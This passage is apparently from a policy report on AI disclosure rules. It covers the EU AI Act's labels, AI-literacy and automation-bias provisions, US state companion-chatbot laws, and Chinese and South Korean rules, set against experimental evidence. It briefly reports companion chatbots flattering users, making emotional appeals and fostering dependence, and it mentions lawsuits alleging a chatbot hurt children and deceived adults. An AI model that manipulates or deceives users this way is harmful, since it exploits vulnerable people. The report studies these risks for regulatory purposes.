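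The guidance on AI agents comes closest to filling this gap. An agent that says "I am an AI acting for the Tenants' Association" reveals something about its purpose, because the listener can guess what such an association wants. But it doesn't reveal whether it was told to inform or to persuade. The experiments have not shown whether naming the sponsor alone would have a similar effect to the full disclosure, which also quoted the chatbot's instructions.

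### Content labels and who doesn't need to use them

An advertising company that posts a deepfake of a celebrity must label it, but the duty doesn't apply to private individuals acting for purely personal reasons. The European Commission gives the example of someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media. The duty also doesn't cover platforms that only distribute other people's content, although the Commission encourages them to preserve labels and other EU laws may impose duties on them.

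Someone scrolling through a feed can't see why one video has a label and the other doesn't. Since unlabelled content can gain credibility when other content carries labels, partial coverage could increase trust in the fan's video. Machine-readable marks are meant to help, because the provider of the video generator must add them no matter who uses it. Platforms could turn these marks into visible labels, but Article 50 doesn't require it, and a screenshot can remove some marks.

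Even where the Act requires a visible label, the label only has to say how the content was made. A publisher can comply with a label that gives a video's origin but doesn't say that the event it shows never happened. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief in misleading posts about half as much as "Manipulated" did. Research on deepfake warnings suggests that viewers also need an account of what really happened.

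The exception for reviewed text may make labels on text more informative. If newspapers follow the rules, a labelled article is one that nobody properly reviewed or for which nobody took editorial responsibility, so readers would have a good reason to trust it less. But they would need to know about the exception, and they can't learn about it from the wording "AI-generated". Otherwise, they may wrongly infer that AI played no part in the unlabelled articles.

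Publishers also have a reason to claim the exception, since labelling an article could reduce readers' trust in them. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use lowered trust in the person who disclosed it. An editor might therefore give an article a quick read to avoid labelling it. The Commission anticipates this and denies the exception where another AI system edits an article and a human only checks its grammar. Enforcing that limit would require evidence of how carefully someone read the text, which is much harder to obtain than evidence that a label is missing.

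The basic case for a notice is simpler for biometric systems. Shoppers usually can't tell that a camera is estimating their mood, so a sign gives them new information. Whether the sign protects people depends on their ability to avoid the camera. A shopper may be able to visit another shop, but a traveller at a border may have no alternative.

### Article 4 and AI literacy

An amendment weakened the Act's rule on staff training before authorities began to enforce it. Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* gives the original wording, which required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. That duty began in February 2025. Linklaters' *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when national authorities would start enforcing it. The amendment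 took effect six days earlier, on 27 July.

Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They should still consider their employees' knowledge and experience, the context in which they will use AI and the people it will affect. But Regulation 2026/1744 adds that companies don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to its preamble, strict duties did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular. The European Commission had originally proposed to go further by making itself and the member states responsible for promoting literacy, instead of placing an unspecified duty on companies.

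The new wording requires an effort instead of a result, which matters because a company can provide a course that doesn't improve anyone's judgment. An employer who handed out a four-minute text like Puppart and Aru's, which showed no clear benefit, could cite it as a measure supporting literacy. An authority might still find it too little for staff who use AI in risky work.

The old wording might not have protected people better. It set no test for sufficient literacy, and companies could have measured literacy with a questionnaire, on which people can score well and still accept AI's errors. Europe mainly lost a legal basis for asking companies to show what their training had achieved.

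Under the amended article, the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the AI Board must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. Either could recommend that employers test staff before and after training on a mix of correct and incorrect output from the systems they use. Such a recommendation would not restore the old duty, but the tests would help employers choose between courses and would produce much of the evidence that is now missing.

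### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 deals with overreliance more directly. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include some used in education, asylum cases and criminal proceedings, as well as some safety-related AI in regulated products. Providers must make it possible for people to oversee these systems effectively. According to the text on activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias.

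The AI Act names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find this remarkable because they know of no earlier EU law that explicitly names a cognitive bias. The European Parliament had already cited experiments on automation bias and called for safe design, meaningful oversight and appropriate training. The final Act doesn't explain the research behind the bias or what staying aware of it involves.

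Awareness is a weak target because people can be aware of a risk without changing what they do. The browser flags that Elangovan and colleagues tested made nearly all users feel more aware of possible harms but changed their messages little. An overseer who knows about automation bias still has to notice which of 200 recommendations is wrong, and needs the time and expertise to check it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by changing when people saw the advice, without teaching them about the bias. A provider could choose such a design to comply with Article 14, but adding a sentence about automation bias to the instructions might be cheaper.

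The law also places this duty on the provider, but much of the problem arises at the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe research in which people's motivation and their employer contribute to automation bias, as well as the system's design. For example, a provider might supply a screen that encourages careful checking, but a welfare office might give each employee only 90 seconds per case. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, but the specific duty on automation bias doesn't apply to deployers.

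Enforcement is difficult too. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, an authority would have to show that the system's recommendation was wrong and that the overseer accepted it because of the system. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that many decisions have no undisputed right answer. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right to follow an AI's suggestion of cancer, but no comparable test can show which of two applicants deserves a university place.

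The problem is smaller if authorities test how people work with a system instead of judging individual decisions. Before using a system, a hospital could give radiologists old scans with known diagnoses and include some wrong suggestions from the AI. The results would show how often these radiologists accepted errors and rejected good advice with this design and workload. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias, and ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself rather than require awareness of it. Such tests would be one way to regulate it where right answers exist.

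The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. An AI diagnostic tool that counts as a high-risk medical device falls under the later date. Until then, doctors' tools are exempt from the identity notice without being subject to the duty aimed at doctors' overreliance.

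### The right to know

A defender of disclosure can accept all these results and still support Article 50, on the grounds that people are entitled to know whether they are dealing with a machine, whatever they do with the information. Doctors tell patients about the risks of an operation, and nobody would call this practice a failure just because most patients go ahead anyway. The European Commission also refers to autonomy and human dignity, not only practical benefits.

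Disclosure can also support accountability. A customer who knows that a chatbot gave the wrong advice can complain about the chatbot, ask for a human or keep a record of the conversation. Journalists and researchers can use machine-readable marks to trace where synthetic images spread. A disclosure rule can be useful because it is easy to enforce, even if each violation does little harm. An authority can quickly establish that a notice is missing, whereas proving that a company manipulated its customers may take months.

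Under this defence, a notice works if people see it, understand it and receive true information, so it should be judged by comprehension rather than trust. The notice in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did well by that standard, since nearly everyone recalled it. But some people who saw no notice also remembered one, so the recall rate overstates how well it worked. A better test would be to ask people with different levels of AI knowledge what they had been talking to and what the notice meant.

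In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, a chatbot reduced belief in a health conspiracy theory nearly twice as much when people thought it was human. Someone who believes people have a right to know when they are talking to an AI must accept losing some of that benefit. This is a reasonable position, because public health agencies could destroy trust if they were found to have passed chatbots off as people. But it means that disclosure needs a moral argument as well as an experimental one.

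The defence also supports more disclosure than Article 50 requires. If people have a right to the information they need to decide freely, a tenant talking to a campaign's chatbot has at least as strong a claim to know the chatbot's instructions as to know that it is a machine, which the tenant has probably already guessed.

### Could weak notices displace stronger duties?

The main reply to the right-to-know defence is that an ineffective notice may do harm by taking the place of a better safeguard. Lawmakers may consider the problem solved once every chatbot has a banner. A company may treat the banner as proof that customers accepted the risks. Customers may assume that an authority has checked any system with an official-looking badge. In each case, the notice could leave people less protected than an obvious gap in the law would.

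The Act contains formal safeguards against this. Compliance with Article 50 does not make a system lawful, and the duties for high-risk systems and other transparency laws still apply. The European Commission adds that duties to inform consumers apply even where the use of AI is so obvious that the Act requires no notice. A companion app may therefore have to explain before the sale that its main feature is AI, regardless of any banner in the chat. These safeguards limit what a company can argue in court, but they can't stop politicians from losing interest.

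The events of 2026 fit the objection but don't prove it. The identity notice, probably the cheapest of the three measures for companies, took effect unchanged and on schedule, while the EU weakened the literacy duty and postponed the rule on automation bias. The preamble to Regulation 2026/1744 attributes the postponement to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and the weaker literacy duty in Article 4 to the burden the original placed on companies. It does not cite the notices as a reason for either change, so the delay might have happened even without the notice requirement in Article 50.

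Disclosure can also lead to stronger rules. Marks and notices help people find out where companies use AI, and complaints about those uses can give lawmakers a reason to act. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* describes Article 50 as a transparency requirement, not a restriction on AI. It will take several years of complaints, court cases and amendments to learn whether Article 50 delays or encourages restrictions. In the meantime, authorities can reduce the risk that disclosure takes the place of stronger rules by refusing to accept an identity notice as evidence that a company has dealt with overreliance or manipulation.

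## Disclosure rules in American states and in Asia

The EU's rule that people must be told they are dealing with AI covers any AI system that interacts directly with them, while most American chatbot laws focus on companion chatbots. The first state laws relied on notices and referrals to crisis services. Newer ones also restrict what chatbots may say to children and how long children may use them. China and South Korea have broader rules, which include requirements to label AI-generated content.

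Captain Compliance's *Chatbot State Laws* counted 11 states with chatbot laws in June 2026, while a bill in Hawaii awaited the governor's signature. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) put the total at 12 as of 1 September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Tobey and colleagues also list eight states with laws specifically on mental-health chatbots. Only Rhode Island is on both lists, so at least 19 states regulate one kind of chatbot or the other.

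For each design, the table shows which error it could correct and which experiment comes closest to testing it. Only the content label has been tested in a form close to the one the law requires.

| Design | Example | Error it could correct | Closest experiment | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice if people might be misled | California's SB 243 | Mistaken identity | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's identity notice | Nearly all participants already knew |
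| Repeated reminders | New York's companion law | Mistaken identity; perhaps over-attribution | Banks and Li's "mindless" description | Participants read it once, before a first chat |
| Answer on request | Utah's HB 452 | Mistaken identity | *Disclosure By Design* | It tested chatbots' answers, not users' beliefs |
| Sponsorship disclosure | Utah's HB 452 | Hidden persuasion | Salvi and colleagues' "Sponsored" labels | Participants were choosing books |
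| Limits on humanlike behaviour | New York's law on minors | Over-attribution | Kirk and colleagues' warmer and colder chatbots | Participants were adults |
| Content label | China's labelling rules | Mistaken identity | The 2024 experiment with Weibo-style posts | It had no labels for suspected AI content |

### Notices where people might be misled

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, requires anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state to display a notice if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. The law has applied since 1 January 2026.

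The EU, by contrast, requires a notice unless it is obvious that the system is AI. If a chatbot fooled one user in ten, the EU would probably require a notice, but California might not, because a reasonable person could still recognise it as AI.

Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, object that exceptions for obvious AI can remove the notice where the emotional risks are greatest. Someone who designs their own companion, for example, obviously knows that it is artificial. Restoring the notice would do little to protect that person, because it would only repeat what they already know.

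### Three-hour reminders

New York requires reminders for users of all ages. According to the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the operator must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, but need not do so more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the operator must repeat the notice at least every three hours. Someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes six times a day might therefore see only one notice in two hours of use.

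An original version of New York's bill, on the State Senate's website, prescribed a fixed notice, either spoken or in bold capitals of at least 16-point type. The final law lets operators choose the wording, so they can leave out the statement quoted earlier, that a companion "is unable to feel human emotion", and any other mention of feelings. That weakens the case for New York's reminder as a remedy for over-attribution. Rhode Island's law does require a notice that the companion lacks human emotions, according to Captain Compliance, and takes effect in January 2027.

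New York legislator Alex Bores argued in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that people know they are using an AI but start to treat it like a human, and that a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached. This argument applies even to users who know what the companion is, but no trial has shown that reminders interrupt attachment.

California's three-hour rule is much narrower because SB 243 requires reminders only for users the operator knows are minors. The reminders must also suggest taking a break. A July 2025 version, described in the California Assembly's *SB 243*, would have required reminders for everyone and restricted rewards that encourage heavier use, but the enacted law includes neither provision. If children used companions less after a reminder, it would be hard to tell whether the statement about AI or the suggestion of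 a break was the cause.

California is already replacing the three-hour rule with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which it enacted in September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Its text doesn't postpone the deletion of the three-hour rule (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*), so California will apparently require no repeated reminders for the first six months of 2027.

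From July, chatbots open to children must repeat the AI notice "periodically during extended interactions", with no fixed interval. By default, children will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those settings.

### Answers on request

Utah's HB 452 covers chatbots that offer something like a confidential conversation with a therapist. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires these chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI before their first use, when they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask.

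Disclosure on request doesn't help users who never think to ask whether they are talking to an AI. Tests like those in *Disclosure By Design* can show whether a chatbot answers that question truthfully, but not whether users believe the answer.

Utah also requires a limited form of intent disclosure. If the chatbot advertises a product during a conversation, it must identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or business relationship behind it. This could counter hidden persuasion, but brief "Sponsored" labels had only a small and uncertain effect in Salvi and colleagues' experiments. Utah goes further and bars suppliers from choosing or customising most advertisements based on what people tell the chatbot. Someone who says they can't sleep, for example, should not be shown an advertisement for sleeping pills as a result.

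According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, Utah's AI office consulted interested groups and made an agreement with the provider of a student mental-health chatbot under a programme for trying out AI regulation. Both helped shape the law, but neither tested whether the notices work.

### Crisis protocols and limits on design

All 12 companion laws require a protocol for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Tobey and colleagues report that operators must detect such messages and refer users to crisis services. Oregon's law also requires further intervention, based on clinical expertise, if a user keeps expressing such thoughts after a referral. These duties can help even users who know they are talking to an AI.

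Several states also restrict claims that a chatbot is a mental-health professional or can provide licensed care. Colorado extends this to other professionals, including lawyers and dietitians. These restrictions could reduce overreliance by keeping chatbots from claiming credentials they lack, but a chatbot that complies can still give wrong advice.

New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, regulates the chatbot's behaviour towards minors in more detail. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines 12 kinds of unsafe feature. They include:

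- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or able to experience human emotions
- implying that it has a personal relationship with the user
- flattering the user or making emotional appeals
- using personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companion chatbots. Operators must check every user's age before offering these features, and they cannot simply accept a user's claim to be an adult.

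Adam's Law contains similar limits. A chatbot must not tell children that it is conscious or capable of emotion, express romantic interest in them, or encourage them to rely on it for emotional support. By default, it also cannot send push notifications or carry memories between conversations, though the memory rules are more flexible for users aged 16 and over.

Limits on humanlike behaviour have stronger evidence behind them than reminders do, because of Kirk and colleagues' trial. But all the trial's participants were adults, so it cannot show whether banning a particular phrase protects teenagers. It also did not test limits on memory or session length.

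A broad design rule can also remove useful signs of uncertainty. New York prohibits outputs "framed as the covered AI companion's personal opinions", so a cautious developer might delete "I think" from every answer.

Adam's Law requires operators to test, by January 2028 and every two years after that, whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features. These tests could reveal that nobody notices a parental control, but they would not show whether using it reduces harm.

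### Arguments over notices and design

California legislators give teenagers' safety as their main reason for the new rules. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Raine had received tips from ChatGPT. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote the law, said that every parent of a teenager had seen the youth mental-health crisis firsthand. OpenAI supported the law, saying it combines protection with continued access.

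Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have barred companion chatbots for children if certain harmful behaviours were foreseeable. In his veto message, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), he warned that the bill could amount to a total ban. He argued that adolescents need to learn how AI works and how to evaluate its output critically. This supports teaching AI literacy, but studies of literacy lessons have mostly tested how learners handle wrong answers and what they believe about AI, not whether the lessons protect children from emotional dependence.

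The research organisation Data & Society argues that legislators rely too heavily on notices. Its policy manager, Oduro, reports in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (2026) that people who used chatbots for emotional support generally knew they were not talking to a human. She wants independent audits and limits on manipulative design for users of every age. She does not give the number of participants, but her account agrees with other interviews with users of companion chatbots.

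Oduro still supports disclosure, but wants regular messages about the chatbot's limitations, the mental-health risks and the signs of dependence, including during emotionally intense conversations. Frei and Sparzynski suggest considering reminders only in emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that reminders could do the most harm in those conversations. These critics of today's notices agree that a fixed timer is a poor choice, but disagree about when a message would help.

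Campos-Castillo adds in The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026) that any harm from reminders would affect some people more than others, because some turn to chatbots when they lack social support or access to medical care. She also says that adults can become vulnerable during changes such as retirement. Laws that protect only minors leave those adults with little protection beyond notices and crisis referrals.

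Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection and AI, says in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that several categories in New York's design rules are broad or undefined. For example, a chatbot's "well done" to a child after a difficult sum might count as encouragement or flattery. The Business Council of New York State objected to an earlier version of the bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* because it covered tutoring and accessibility tools. The final law exempts some narrow business and research tools but has no specific exemption for education.

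Companies may have a commercial interest in narrower definitions. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Their objections to broader definitions may still be sound, but regulators should check which products a proposed exemption would cover.

### China and South Korea

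China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI content that could mislead the public, as well as hidden labels in file metadata. Unlike the EU's rules, they also require private individuals to declare AI-generated content they post.

Chinese platforms must also check uploads for AI-generated content. If a file's metadata shows that it is AI-generated, the platform labels it as such. If only the user declares it, the label says the content may be AI-generated. If there is no metadata or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI. This should leave fewer AI images unlabelled than a system that depends on honest users, but a detector can also flag a genuine photograph. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, false warnings made people less likely to rely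 on real videos.

The 2024 experiment with Weibo-style posts took place before these rules began and didn't test the labels for possible or suspected AI content, so the effect of those labels on readers is unknown.

China also has rules for humanlike AI services. The draft published in December 2025 required providers to tell users that they were interacting with AI, remind them again if they showed signs of dependence, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. It also prohibited providers from designing services to create dependence or replace social contact. A reminder triggered by signs of dependence could reach people a timer would miss, but it requires the provider to monitor users' emotional states. None of the experiments on companion chatbots tested such a reminder.

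South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance when a product or service uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Companies must also label generative AI output, and make the disclosure clear when the output is hard to distinguish from reality. Both requirements address the risk that people won't recognize AI or its output. The experiments on identity notices and content labels are therefore relevant, but none tested the Korean wording.

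### Enforcement

The penalties differ widely. Utah can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. Captain Compliance puts the maximum under New York's companion law at $15,000 a day, and the state's new law on minors allows up to $25,000 per violation. South Korea's maximum fine for a missing notice is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, but the government announced that it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

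California's SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An injury caused by a missing reminder would be difficult to prove, since nobody has shown that reminders prevent harm.

When New York's companion law took effect, Attorney General Letitia James said she would not hesitate to hold companies accountable (WSHU, 2025). No penalty for a missing notice under the American companion laws appears to have become public. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, but ABC News reports that they relied on consumer protection laws.

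There also seems to be no public audit of how many companion chatbots display the required notices. Adam's Law will require independent audits of child safety, and California's attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A higher number could mean that more users were in distress or that the chatbot had become better at recognising distress. Industry groups opposing a further California bill in January 2026 complained that nobody had yet been able to see how SB 243 worked in practice. California replaced its reminders for minors eight months later, before operators had filed any reports.
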